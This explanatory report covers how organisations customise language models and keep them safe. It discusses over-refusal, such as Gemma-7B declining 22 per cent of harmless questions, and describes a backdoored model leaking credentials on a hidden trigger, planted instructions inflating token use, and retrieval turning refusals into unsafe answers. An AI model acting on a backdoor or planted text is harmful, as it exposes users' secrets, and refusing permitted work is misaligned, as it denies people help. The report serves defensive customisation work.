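# Responsible Customisation of Large Language Models

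## What it means to customise a language model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. A few developers train such models for general use, and many other organisations then adapt them. For example, a bank may want an assistant that can answer questions about its products, and a hospital may want discharge letters in its house format. Customisation means any change that fits a general model to a particular use, whether through written instructions, documents supplied with each question, or further training.

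Customisation can leave a model less safe, less truthful or less helpful than the one its developer released, though most organisations that customise models do not intend this. The reasons lie in how the model acquired those qualities.

### How a model becomes an assistant

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer gathers an enormous body of text, most of it from the web, and software splits it into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, *From Tokens to Agents*, 2026). Dolma, a public pretraining dataset, contains three trillion tokens. At each position in the text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Training adjusts the model's weights, or parameters, which are the billions of numbers it uses to compute its output, so that the token that came next in the text becomes more probable.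 The developer stops collecting text on some date, called the knowledge cutoff, and pretraining gives the model no information about anything later.

A pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as answering a question. When researchers gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, a question about a short computer program, it produced four multiple-choice options, as if the question came from an exam. It gave a proper answer only about half the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. About 40 contractors did the human work in this three-step process.

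1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score. Its training pushes the score of the preferred answer in each pair above the score of the other.
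3. The first model then generated answers to about 31,000 further prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted its weights so that answers with high scores became more likely.

The second and third steps together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The final training runs for the largest InstructGPT model used less than 2 per cent as much computation as its pretraining.

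However, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that perhaps InstructGPT's greatest limitation was that, in most cases, it followed the user's instruction even where harm could result. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes training that addressed this. Some crowdworkers asked a model for help while others tried to provoke it into harmful answers, and at each turn they chose between two responses. Models trained only on the helpfulness choices were far easier to provoke than models trained on both kinds, so developers had to train refusal separately.

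Current models go through more stages. Many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Another addition is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces the reward model with what *OLMo-Detect* (2026) calls a "deterministic rule-based verifier", such as a program that checks the answer to a sum. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), the conversational version of Olmo 3, a fully open model family, went through pretraining, two further stages on large bodies of text, supervised training on examples, DPO and finally verifiable rewards. The order varies, and according to *Represented but misread* (2026), the developers of Apertus 1.5, another open model, put reinforcement learning before DPO and finished with a separate alignment stage.

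Most customisers start from what is usually called an aligned model, meaning one that its developer has already trained to follow instructions and decline harmful requests.

### The ways to customise a model

Methods of customising a language model change either the text the model receives or its weights. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) make this distinction in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, a survey of 48 techniques, partly because practitioners blur it. They note that even "fine-tuning" can mean updating all the weights, updating some of them, or training a small added component. Here the term covers all three and means further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset.

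The cheapest method is a **system prompt**, a standing instruction that the software places before every conversation, such as a description of the assistant's role and the topics it should avoid. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) gave pretrained models a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a polite assistant. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour. A model that follows instructions well will also follow harmful ones. When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but when instructed to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3.

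In **retrieval**, software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and inserts them into the prompt. The model can then draw on a current price list, or a policy written after its knowledge cutoff, without any change to its weights.

**Supervised fine-tuning.** The customiser collects example prompts, writes or selects a good answer to each, and trains the model to reproduce those answers. The quantity that training tries to make small, the loss, is

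loss = − Σ log p(target token | the prompt and the target tokens before it)

where the sum runs over every token of every example answer. A target token to which the model already gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one to which it gives 0.01 adds about 4.6, so training works hardest on the answers the model finds least likely. The datasets can be tiny. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50.

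**LoRA.** Fine-tuning all the weights of a large model takes a great deal of memory, because the training software must keep several extra numbers for each weight it adjusts. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021), gets round this. A model stores most of its weights in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to the original:

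W′ = W + BA

LoRA customises a weight matrix W by adding the product of two thin matrices, B and A, and training only those two. In practice the software also multiplies BA by a constant. If W has 4096 rows and 4096 columns and the rank, which is the width of the thin matrices, is 8, then B has 4096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4096 columns. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trained values as the rank times the sum of W's two dimensions, which is 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536 in this example. The full matrix has 16.8 million values, so LoRA trains about 0.4 per cent as many. B starts at zero, so the customised model is identical to the original until the first training step. Subtracting the scaled product after training restores the original.

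Although LoRA trains relatively few parameters, the product BA is a 4096 by 4096 matrix, so it can change all 16.8 million entries of W at once, but only in the limited patterns that B and A can express. Those patterns are usually enough. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning from small and medium-sized instruction datasets, and in reinforcement learning it did so even at rank 1. It did worse than full fine-tuning on datasets that exceeded the capacity of the added matrices.

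**Preference training and reinforcement learning.** Customisers can also use the developer's later training methods. In preference training, such as RLHF and DPO, the model learns from judgements of which of two answers is better. OpenAI recommends DPO for subjective qualities such as tone and politeness, which people may recognise more easily than they can define. Reinforcement fine-tuning is for tasks with a measurable result. The customiser supplies a grader, a program that scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely (OpenAI, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*).

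In May 2026 OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had not used it before. Existing customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027, according to a company email quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on its developer forum. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models. The alternative is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. In August 2026 the American legal technology company Harvey announced its first in-house model, trained from the Chinese open model Kimi K3, as reported in TMTPost's *OpenAI的“亲儿子”，想要用中国开源模型拿回自主权*. An organisation that customises an open-weight model gains control over the weights, but also takes on work that a hosted service might have done for it.

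### Safety, truthfulness and helpfulness

Safety means that the model's output does not cause or assist harm. Researchers often test it by sending harmful requests and counting how many the model declines. Truthfulness means not stating falsehoods, which includes admitting ignorance and not agreeing with a user's errors. A model that tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy is called sycophantic. Helpfulness means doing what the user needs. A model can be unhelpful because it is incompetent or because it over-refuses, which means declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

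The three criteria come from Askell and colleagues, who in 2021 called an AI system aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". They chose the words partly because they are easy to remember, and conceded that all three are at least somewhat subjective. They wrote that the best behaviour would be a compromise between the three, and that those who deploy a system would have to take responsibility for how they define alignment and how far they have achieved it, a responsibility that applies directly to customisers.

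A few months later Ouyang and colleagues turned the formula into written instructions for the contractors who rated InstructGPT, but replaced honesty with truthfulness. Honesty depends on whether a speaker's statements match the speaker's beliefs, and the researchers had no way to find out what a model believes, so they measured whether its statements were true. When the criteria conflicted, contractors were to rate truthful and harmless answers above helpful ones in most cases. They could favour a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medical or legal advice. This rule applied only to the final evaluation, and the same contractors had put helpfulness first when producing the training data.

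Later researchers have not agreed on how to define the three aims. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritization First, Principles Second*, found that some studies equate honesty with factual accuracy, while others stress admitting ignorance or refusing to pander. They argue that the priority given to each of the aims should depend on the setting.

Suppose a pharmacy chain sets up an assistant, and a customer writes: "My brand of painkiller has been found unsafe. Write a note telling my family to switch to the generic version." The two products contain the same drug, so the premise makes no sense. An assistant focused on being helpful would write the note, while one focused on being truthful would explain that the products are equivalent and decline to write the note as requested. The note could also be dangerous, because a relative who believes it may take both products and double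 the dose.

*When Helpfulness Backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models of the time with requests that wrongly treated equivalent drugs as different. The models complied in up to 100 per cent of cases, even when they had the knowledge to recognise the error. They did markedly better when prompts allowed them to refuse and encouraged them to recall the facts first. Fine-tuning on examples of illogical requests also helped markedly, so customisation can repair such a fault as well as cause one.

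Other conflicts at the same counter are harder to resolve. A parent with a feverish child and a person contemplating self-harm may use the same words to ask for the maximum dose of paracetamol. Answering everyone may help someone harm themselves, but refusing everyone would deny the parent information they need.

### What the training objective leaves out

To fine-tune a model, the pharmacy chain collects 500 past exchanges about opening hours, repeat prescriptions and stock, and trains the model on them with the loss given above. That loss is computed only on the tokens of the 500 answers. None of the exchanges contains a dangerous request, so the loss does not rise if the model stops declining them. It also does not rise if the model starts to agree with customers' mistakes. Preference training and reinforcement fine-tuning have the same gap whenever the customiser's preference pairs or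 grader concern only the task.

Language models generally have no separate weights for refusals that training could leave untouched. The model computes an answer about stock and a refusal to help with a poisoning from the same weights, so an adjustment meant to improve the first can disrupt the second. This also applies to LoRA, which keeps the original weights W fixed but adds a trained update BA, so the model computes its output from W + BA. Safety drift is the resulting loss of safe behaviour between the original model and its customised version, and even training on harmless examples can cause it.

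When Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on human preferences, its scores fell on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, a decline they called an "alignment tax". Their training objective already penalised the model for drifting too far from the supervised model they had started from, but it did not reward the abilities that got worse. Adding a term that rewarded the model for predicting ordinary pretraining text reversed most of the decline, whereas strengthening the penalty did not. The basic supervised loss includes neither the penalty nor the pretraining term. It rewards performance on a company's own use case, which the researchers noted is generally what companies want from fine-tuning.

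Ordinary testing can also miss the damage. OpenAI advises customers to set aside part of their dataset before training and to compare the fine-tuned model with the original on that part. This is a good way to check whether the model has learned the task. But the exchanges the pharmacy chain sets aside, like the rest of its data, are about opening hours and stock, so a model that had lost all its refusals could still beat the original on them.

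## The steps that published frameworks prescribe

The training loss and the held-out exchanges measure only performance on the task, so a customiser has to plan how to measure anything else. Several organisations have published processes for this, and most follow roughly the same order: deciding how the model should behave, testing it, preparing data, training, testing again, putting safeguards around the model and monitoring it in use. The oldest is the only one whose creators ran the whole process and published measurements. The others mostly compile recommended practices.

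### PALMS, a process with measured results

*Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (Solaiman and Dennison, June 2021) describes a seven-step process for changing a model's behaviour on sensitive topics with a very small dataset. Solaiman and Dennison did the work at OpenAI, starting from pretrained GPT-3 models.

1. **Choose topics.** They listed topics they considered sensitive and selected eight broad categories, such as "Human Characteristics and Behavior".
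2. **Describe the wanted behaviour.** They wrote positions for each category. In the example above, the model should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty and treat attractiveness as subjective.
3. **Write prompts.** They wrote 80 questions. Seventy covered broad subjects such as history, science and government policy, and ten targeted categories in which the model had done badly at first. One of the ten was "What makes a person beautiful?"
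4. **Write answers.** A professional writer produced answers of 40 to 340 words. For the ten targeted questions the writer worked from an outline based on the positions. Solaiman and Dennison checked the other answers against the positions and changed them where necessary.
5. **Fine-tune** the model on the 80 questions and answers.
6. **Evaluate** it on new questions.
7. **Repeat**, adding examples where the model is still weak. They did this once.

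They tested the process on models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Because any well-written text might improve a model's output, they also fine-tuned control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia, similar in length to the 80 answers. They then asked the original, control and values-targeted models five questions from each sensitive category, and collected three answers per question from each model.

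The Perspective API, an automatic tool, estimated how likely a reader was to find each answer toxic. Earlier researchers had found that the tool wrongly flagged words for some identities and was more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Because of these biases, Solaiman and Dennison also hired three people to rate each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the written positions. The raters did not know which model had produced which answer.

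The values-targeted models had consistently lower toxicity scores and higher human ratings, and the ratings improved with model size. Among the largest models, the original had the highest average toxicity, followed by the control model and then the values-targeted model. Good prose therefore accounted for only part of the improvement. On most tests of general ability, the largest values-targeted model scored within 1 per cent of the original.

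A third measure gave more mixed results. The researchers had the models complete phrases about gender, religion and race 800 times each and looked at the most common descriptive words. The original models' top words for Jewish people included a slur and "Holocaust". The values-targeted models' top words left these out but included "Intelligence", which is also a stereotype. Some of the smaller values-targeted models still associated Muslims with terrorism. A model can therefore move towards its written target and still pick up a bias that the target does not mention, and human ratings alone might not have revealed it.

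The experiment is good evidence that 80 examples can move a model towards a stated position. It is weaker evidence about customising a current model, because Solaiman and Dennison taught the values directly to models that had no safety training, whereas a customiser with an aligned model wants to keep its safe behaviour while teaching it something else. All the evaluation questions concerned the sensitive categories, so the experiment did not measure whether the models became over-cautious elsewhere. It also did not test whether the new behaviour lasted after further training on a business task.

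The raters also measured agreement with positions that Solaiman and Dennison had chosen. The researchers based these positions on US and international human rights law, which they described as the perspective they felt able to model. They acknowledged that powerful institutions shape US law and industry priorities, and that setting one position for a large group can marginalise minorities within it. In their view, no single entity should decide how models ought to behave everywhere.

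Solaiman and Dennison presented PALMS as a relatively cheap method that many groups could use. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022), a study of value conflicts in GPT-3, welcomes the human involvement but describes the process as expensive in labour, time and money. It also stresses that the values of the engineers, writers and raters all matter. Both descriptions of the cost are fair, because eighty answers cost very little compared with pretraining, but each new set of values needs its own positions, writer and raters. Solaiman and Dennison conceded that doing this for many cultures would be difficult.

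Raza and colleagues took a related approach in *Developing Safe and Responsible Large Language Models* (2024). They drew up a taxonomy of unsafe content, had experts label texts with it, and paired unsafe texts with safe versions. They then fine-tuned a model that already had safety training to rewrite unsafe texts as safe ones. The pairs, which PALMS lacks, show the model what to change in a text and what to keep. The researchers reported less biased output with little loss of knowledge. However, their main result concerns one specialised model, and rewriting a biased paragraph is a narrower skill than deciding whether to answer a dangerous question, so the result does not show that other organisations would get safer products by following the same steps.

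### Guides for people who build on open models

Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* is for companies that build products with its open-weight Llama models. The September 2024 edition, which accompanied Llama 3.2, divides the work into four stages: determining the use case, aligning the model, aligning the system around it, and giving users ways to report problems.

In the first stage, the company writes a content policy that sets out what the product may and may not produce, taking account of its audience and local law. Meta warns that any policy will lead the model to refuse some harmless requests and answer some harmful ones. If a policy forbids help with scams, a model that applies it strictly may refuse to explain how a Ponzi scheme works, or even how to protect oneself from identity theft. A model that applies it loosely will answer those questions but also let more harmful requests through.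 Meta considers it "probably impossible" to avoid this trade-off and leaves each developer to decide how to balance the two errors. The trade-off is unavoidable for a model that cannot reliably tell harmless requests from harmful ones, but a model that distinguishes them better can make fewer mistakes of both kinds. Meta expects overall safety to improve as models advance.

The second stage contains what Meta calls the responsible fine-tuning flow, which has three steps.

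**Prepare data.** The developer cleans the dataset, checks it for bias, and splits it into parts for training, validation and testing. The examples should represent the people who will use the product, including the languages they speak. Meta advises against automatically removing all problematic text, because a model trained without unsafe content may not recognise it or handle it properly.

To **train the model**, Meta suggests supervised examples that cover both helpfulness and safety, and preference training with judgements from people or a model. It also describes context distillation, in which the developer places an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a hostile prompt and records the model's answer. Fine-tuning on such answers teaches the model to associate hostile prompts with safe responses.

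**Evaluate and improve.** The developer tests the model on the task and on safety benchmarks, using automatic scoring, human raters or a judge model (a language model that scores another model's answers). A red team, a group of people who try to provoke bad behaviour, looks for weaknesses the benchmarks miss. If the training data contained personal information, Meta also recommends checking whether the model has memorised any of it.

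These three steps omit an important check, a safety test of the model before training. If the pharmacy chain followed them literally, it might find that its finished assistant declined 85 per cent of dangerous requests, but it could not tell whether training had changed that rate, because the original model might have declined 84 per cent or 99 per cent.

The third stage deals with everything around the model. Meta expects safeguards trained into a model to fail sometimes, so it recommends filters on what users send and what the model returns. The simplest filter is a list of forbidden phrases. This would work badly for a pharmacy because, as Meta points out, words that are sexually suggestive in one setting can be ordinary medical terms in another. Classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into categories, can take account of meaning but are harder to build. Filters need to cover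 every language the product is available in, since a model may write fluently in a language in which nobody has checked its safety. Meta also advises developers to retest the whole product after changing a prompt, because an instruction that solves one problem can create another.

Once the product is in use, developers track how often users report its answers, and read both the reports and a sample of other outputs. They can use what they find in the next round of training.

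Google published its Responsible Generative AI Toolkit in February 2024 alongside Gemma, its family of open-weight models, and later that year extended it to other developers' models. The toolkit prescribes many of the same steps. Developers write content policies, tune or prompt the model to follow them, evaluate it, and add safeguards such as ShieldGemma, a set of classifiers for harmful text. Its most useful addition is to separate development evaluations, which the team building the model runs throughout its work, from assurance evaluations, which a different group runs at major milestones with test data the builders have not seen. Builders who see the same test every week tend to adjust the model until it passes, so their scores become a less reliable guide to how the model will behave with real users. A small company without a second team can still keep one set of test questions away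 from whoever trains the model.

Parthasarathy and colleagues at University College Dublin wrote for a more technical audience in *The Ultimate Guide to Fine-Tuning LLMs from Basics to Breakthroughs* (2024). Their pipeline has seven stages:

1. dataset preparation
2. model initialisation, which means choosing and loading the model
3. setting up the training environment
4. fine-tuning
5. evaluation and validation
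6. deployment
7. monitoring and maintenance

The pipeline addresses safety mainly at the fifth stage, which covers safety benchmarks and classifiers such as Llama Guard, and again at the seventh, where the operator monitors prompts and responses. It starts with the data and has no separate stage for deciding how the model should behave. An engineer could therefore reach the fifth stage with a trained model but no agreed description of safe behaviour to test it against.

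### Checking the file before testing the model

The newest guidance, *Risk Management for Open-Weight Models in Enterprise*, starts earlier, with whether the downloaded model is the one its developer published. This joint paper from Microsoft and NVIDIA provides a taxonomy of risks, evaluations to measure them, and controls. Scovetta (2026) announced it on 16 October in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*.

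Markovic (2026), in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, summarised the paper, in which Microsoft and NVIDIA argue that open weights do not by themselves make a system risky, and that the risk also depends on how an organisation uses the model and what protections surround it. Open and closed models differ in who supplies those protections. A company that uses a closed model through an online service often gets the provider's filters and security monitoring with it. Developers often distribute open-weight models as bare files, and anyone who has the files can alter or remove the model's safety behaviour.

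The guidance sorts the dangers into five categories, which it divides further into 30 types of risk:

- cybersecurity
- data protection
- content
- interaction between people and AI
- bias

Some of the 30 risk areas have little to do with refusing dangerous requests. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026), which reports safety training of NVIDIA's Nemotron models on four of the areas, gives several examples, including profiling, in which a model ranks or sorts people by traits it has guessed, such as religion or national origin, and excessive token generation, in which planted instructions make the model produce needless text at the company's expense. A test suite that only counted refusals of dangerous requests would miss the second entirely.

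Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior". Provenance means where a file came from and whether anyone has changed it since. Companies usually check it with a cryptographic signature. The publisher computes a short fingerprint of the model file and signs it with a secret key. The company that downloads the file computes the fingerprint again and uses the publisher's public key to check that the two match. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. If a model has no signature, the company should record the model's integrity as an open risk.

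Behavioural testing cannot replace this check, because a tampered model may behave normally in every test. According to Markovic, researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery used an open model, a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to build a small model with a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. When the model encountered the trigger in OpenAI's Codex command-line tool, it disclosed the project's credentials. A tester who did not know the trigger could have found the backdoor only by including the trigger in a test by chance.

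A valid signature shows who published the file and that nobody has altered it, but a publisher can sign a badly trained model, so the behavioural tests are still necessary. If the company fine-tunes all the weights, the result no longer matches the publisher's signature, and the company needs to sign and record its own version. With LoRA, it can store the small added matrices in a separate file, so the original stays unchanged and can still be checked against the publisher's signature.

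The paper's most important warning for customisers is that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without reducing its performance on tasks. Merging combines the weights of several models into one, and compressing makes a model smaller, often by storing each weight with fewer digits. Companies do both for ordinary reasons such as cost. Testing on the pharmacy chain's held-out exchanges would not reveal the damage. Safety scores published for an original model are also weak evidence of the safety of a compressed copy that someone else has uploaded.

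In its guide, Meta writes that fine-tuning "introduces additional layers of safety mitigations", which is true when the training data includes safety examples. Microsoft and NVIDIA, by contrast, describe what can happen when nobody has planned for safety. A customiser should assume the second case applies until tests show otherwise.

### The frameworks compared

The table compares the five processes. It has no column for Raza and colleagues because they describe the training of one specialised model.

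| Step | PALMS | Meta | Google | Seven-stage pipeline | Microsoft and NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Written positions for eight categories | Use case and content policy | Content policies for the product | No separate stage | The intended use and what could go wrong in it |
| Baseline test | Same tests on the original model | Not a step in the fine-tuning flow | Development evaluations can supply one | No separate stage | Check the file's origin, then its behaviour |
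| Data | 80 questions with written answers | Representative examples, cautious filtering | Examples that follow the policies | Dataset preparation | Data protection is a risk category |
| Training | Supervised fine-tuning | Supervised and preference training, context distillation | Supervised and preference training | Model choice, set-up and fine-tuning | A possible cause of weaker protections |
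| Retest | Toxicity, human ratings, word associations, general ability | Task tests, safety benchmarks, red team | Assurance evaluations by a separate group | Validation, safety benchmarks and classifiers | Evaluations for the listed risks |
| Safeguards | None | Filters on inputs and outputs | Classifiers such as ShieldGemma | Safety classifiers, mainly as an evaluation tool | Controls that a provider would otherwise supply |
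| Monitoring | None | User reports and manual review | Not a main component | Monitoring and maintenance | The company may have to supply its own |

The frameworks agree most on data and retesting and least on the baseline test. Only PALMS reports results for both the original and customised models on the same questions. However, it stops before release, so it doesn't cover filters or problems that appear only with real users. A company would have to combine at least two of these frameworks to cover every row.

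### Advice, evidence and pass marks

Even the evidence for PALMS as a whole comes from one laboratory, one family of models and a single round of improvement. The guides from Meta and Google and the seven-stage pipeline draw on research into particular techniques, but their recommendations rest largely on experience and common sense. Nobody has given one of these guides to half of a group of companies and compared the safety of the resulting products. Such an experiment would be expensive, and serious failures may be too rare to measure. Individual steps are easier to test, and several have much better evidence behind them than any complete process.

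The Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance falls somewhere in between. Companies can use its evaluations to measure particular risks. On 1 December 2026, NVIDIA followed it with Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for assessing risks and possible remedies, according to TMTPost's *英伟达推出Model Risk Bench，联合微软构建AI模型风险评估体系*. Coverage is still uneven. Scale AI chose its four areas because open models scored poorly on them or no public benchmark existed, and it had to build its own test for profiling.

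The frameworks give customisers little help in deciding what score is good enough. Solaiman and Dennison repeat their steps "as necessary", and Meta tells developers to continue "until satisfied" with the results on held-out tests. Google refers to launch criteria but leaves developers to set them. NVIDIA gives slightly more guidance in an earlier safety recipe for open models, which calls for retesting both safety and task accuracy after training and comparing the results with business and safety thresholds.

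A single published threshold would not suit every organisation, because the same failure can do more harm in one use than in another. A refusal that merely annoys the user of a coding assistant could leave a pharmacy customer without a correct dose, and a wrong answer could do more harm still. But an organisation that chooses its own threshold after training will be tempted to choose one that its model already meets. It should therefore write down a release gate, the set of test results that the customised model must meet before anyone uses it, before training starts.

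## Writing down the target behaviour and choosing a method

A release gate needs a description of good behaviour to measure against, and "safe and helpful" is too vague. Two testers could disagree about whether the same answer about sleeping tablets passes. A specification settles such disagreements before anyone trains or tests a model. It states who will use the model, which requests the model should fulfil or decline, what it should do in borderline cases, which aim takes priority when aims conflict, and what test result would stop the project.

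The description of the target behaviour should also state what the model has access to, as Huang and colleagues recommend. An assistant connected to the ordering system needs stricter limits than one that can only talk about prescriptions, because it can place a bad order as well as give bad advice.

A specification of the target behaviour can be very detailed. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Safety Alignment*, worked with professional red-teamers to write specifications for five realistic organisations. The one for a game studio permits blood and dead bodies but forbids severed limbs. The researchers test each specification with requests it wholly permits, requests it wholly forbids, and requests that mix the two.

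### A specification for a pharmacy assistant

The pharmacy chain might write the following. The percentage is only an illustration.

- Users: adult members of the public, who may be ill, distressed or asking on behalf of a child.
- Permitted: opening hours, stock, repeat prescriptions, and what a medicine's printed leaflet says about doses, side effects and interactions.
- Forbidden: diagnosing an illness, suggesting a dose above the leaflet's maximum, changing a prescription, or helping anyone to cause injury.
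- Borderline cases: if a question has both an ordinary and a dangerous reading, give the leaflet's answer and say where to get help. If the answer depends on age, pregnancy or other medicines, ask, or pass the customer to a pharmacist.
- Conflicts: preventing serious injury comes before completeness, so the assistant may withhold a fact. It may never state a false one. Both rules come before doing what the customer asked.
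- Stopping: no release if the assistant suggests any dose above the leaflet's maximum in testing, declines fewer dangerous requests than the original model, or turns away more than 5 per cent of ordinary leaflet questions. If two rounds of repair do not cure the dosing errors, the project ends.

| Request | Status | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| "What's the most paracetamol I can take in a day?" | Permitted, with a possible dangerous reading | Give the leaflet's adult maximum and ask whether the dose is for a child. Warn that many cold remedies also contain paracetamol, and that anyone who has taken too much needs urgent help even if they feel well. |
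| "My mother takes warfarin. Can she have ibuprofen, and can you raise the strength of her next repeat?" | Mixed | Explain that the combination can cause bleeding and that she should speak to the pharmacist before taking ibuprofen. Say that only the prescriber can change the strength. |
| "How many of my husband's sleeping tablets would stop him waking up?" | Forbidden | Decline to give a number, ask whether anyone is in danger now, and give the emergency and crisis numbers. |

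The first answer must suit both a worried parent and someone contemplating self-harm. The parent learns a safe limit from the leaflet's maximum, but the other person also learns roughly where the safe range ends, so the answer includes the warning and the offer of help. Refusing to give the figure would not protect anyone, because it is printed on the box.

### Ranking the aims by context

The same specification would fail in a hospital's poisons unit, where a doctor treating an overdose needs to know the lethal dose. Huang and colleagues therefore propose a "priority order" that ranks helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness for each combination of task, user group and level of risk. They put harmlessness first in education, but in creative work they put helpfulness first and honesty second, within the limits of harmlessness. The order can also change during a task. A financial advice assistant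 should explore options freely while a client is setting goals, but must be strict about disclosing risks when the client is about to invest.

They object to a fixed order of priorities because any single order will be wrong in some cases. Filtering strict enough for children would withhold details of a software flaw from the engineer who has to fix it, while a rule that always put helpfulness first would give those details to an attacker. Sometimes neither answering nor refusing is safe. Huang and colleagues point out that for someone in a mental-health emergency, a harmful answer and a refusal can both make the symptoms worse.

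They express the ranking mathematically as a comparison that works like alphabetical order: choose the model with the best score on the first aim, and look at the second aim only to break ties. Suppose safety comes first, and model A declines 100 per cent of dangerous requests but answers only 20 per cent of ordinary ones, while model B declines 99 per cent and answers 95 per cent. The strict rule chooses A, which is nearly useless. Huang and colleagues also give a relaxed rule:

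maximise the second aim, subject to: first aim ≥ best achievable score − ε

With a tolerance ε of one percentage point, the rule selects B, so the size of the tolerance can matter more than the order.

Some of Huang and colleagues' examples are less convincing. For young pupils they suggest weights of 0.8 for harmlessness, 0.2 for helpfulness and zero for honesty, although they describe honesty about the system's abilities as the foundation in education. A tutor that scored well on those weights could teach falsehoods, but it would fail the minimum scores their framework also requires on separate measures such as factual accuracy. The proposal works best if all three aims have minimum scores and the ranking applies only once those are met. Huang and colleagues concede that nobody can precisely quantify how the aims interact.

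They say less about who is entitled to set the ranking. Zhang and colleagues suggest that authorised experts at the customer organisation should write the safety rules and the model's provider should review and, if necessary, amend them. Ordinary users could not change them. This prevents someone who wants to abuse the model from changing the rules. Zhang and colleagues leave the question of whose values the rules should express to continuing public debate.

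For the pharmacy, the law on medicines and the developer's terms of use already set some limits. Within them, the pharmacist professionally responsible for advice has a better claim to decide than the engineers or the sales department, because the pharmacist understands the harm and is accountable for it. The pharmacy should also consult customers, since both bad advice and needless refusals can harm them. An individual customer could reasonably choose the language or length of an answer, but not the dose limit. Whoever decides should sign and date the ranking and keep it with the test results and the model version, so that an auditor can later reconstruct the decision.

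### Prompting, retrieval or fine-tuning

Once the specification exists, the customiser can ask which method is likely to meet it at the lowest cost and risk.

| Method | What it can change | Main costs | How to undo it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Role, tone, permitted topics | Writing and testing; a little extra computation per request | Delete or edit the text | The model follows a long or complex prompt only in part |
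| Retrieval | The facts available to the model | Maintaining the documents and search software; longer inputs | Remove a document or switch the search off | Wrong or dangerous material reaches the answer, and refusals may weaken |
| LoRA | Habits such as format, style and task skill | Good examples, training, full retesting, repetition for each new base model | Detach the added matrices | Safety drift |
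| Full fine-tuning | The same habits, with more capacity for large datasets | As for LoRA, with much more memory | Restore a saved copy of the original | Safety drift |

Prompting is worth trying first because a mistake can be corrected with an hour of editing. Retrieval suits facts that change, such as stock levels or the contents of a revised leaflet. Fine-tuning is a poor way to teach such facts because every correction requires another round of training. It makes more sense when a model has the information but still does the task badly, for example by ignoring a required format.

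A prompt can be a lasting change, though people often think of prompts as temporary and fine-tuning as permanent. Afdideh and colleagues note that the persistence of a prompt or a retrieved document depends on whether it belongs to a single request or to a maintained production configuration. A system prompt that shapes every conversation for a year needs a version number and a safety test, like any other lasting change.

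### Retrieval can weaken refusals

Retrieval (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG) can make a model's answers less safe, even though it seems the safest way to add knowledge because it leaves the weights alone and the organisation chooses the documents. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions, first alone and then with the five most relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia. Eight of the models gave markedly more unsafe answers with the documents. For Llama-3-8B, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3 to 9.2 per cent.

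Dangerous documents accounted for only a small part of the rise. About 95 per cent of the sets of paragraphs contained no harmful answer, yet Llama-3-8B still answered unsafely 7.9 per cent of the time with those safe sets. The model sometimes put harmless information to harmful use, such as turning an article on police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. It sometimes added dangerous knowledge of its own, despite an instruction to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training, which mostly uses bare questions, does not carry over well to summarising sources. Their test changed both the instructions and the documents, so the documents may not account for the whole effect.

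The size of the effect varied widely between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate was 0.7 per cent with safe documents, up from 0.3 per cent without any. Gemma-7B also looked safe, but it refused 22 per cent of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents it was given, so much of its apparent safety was due to its poor ability to answer questions.

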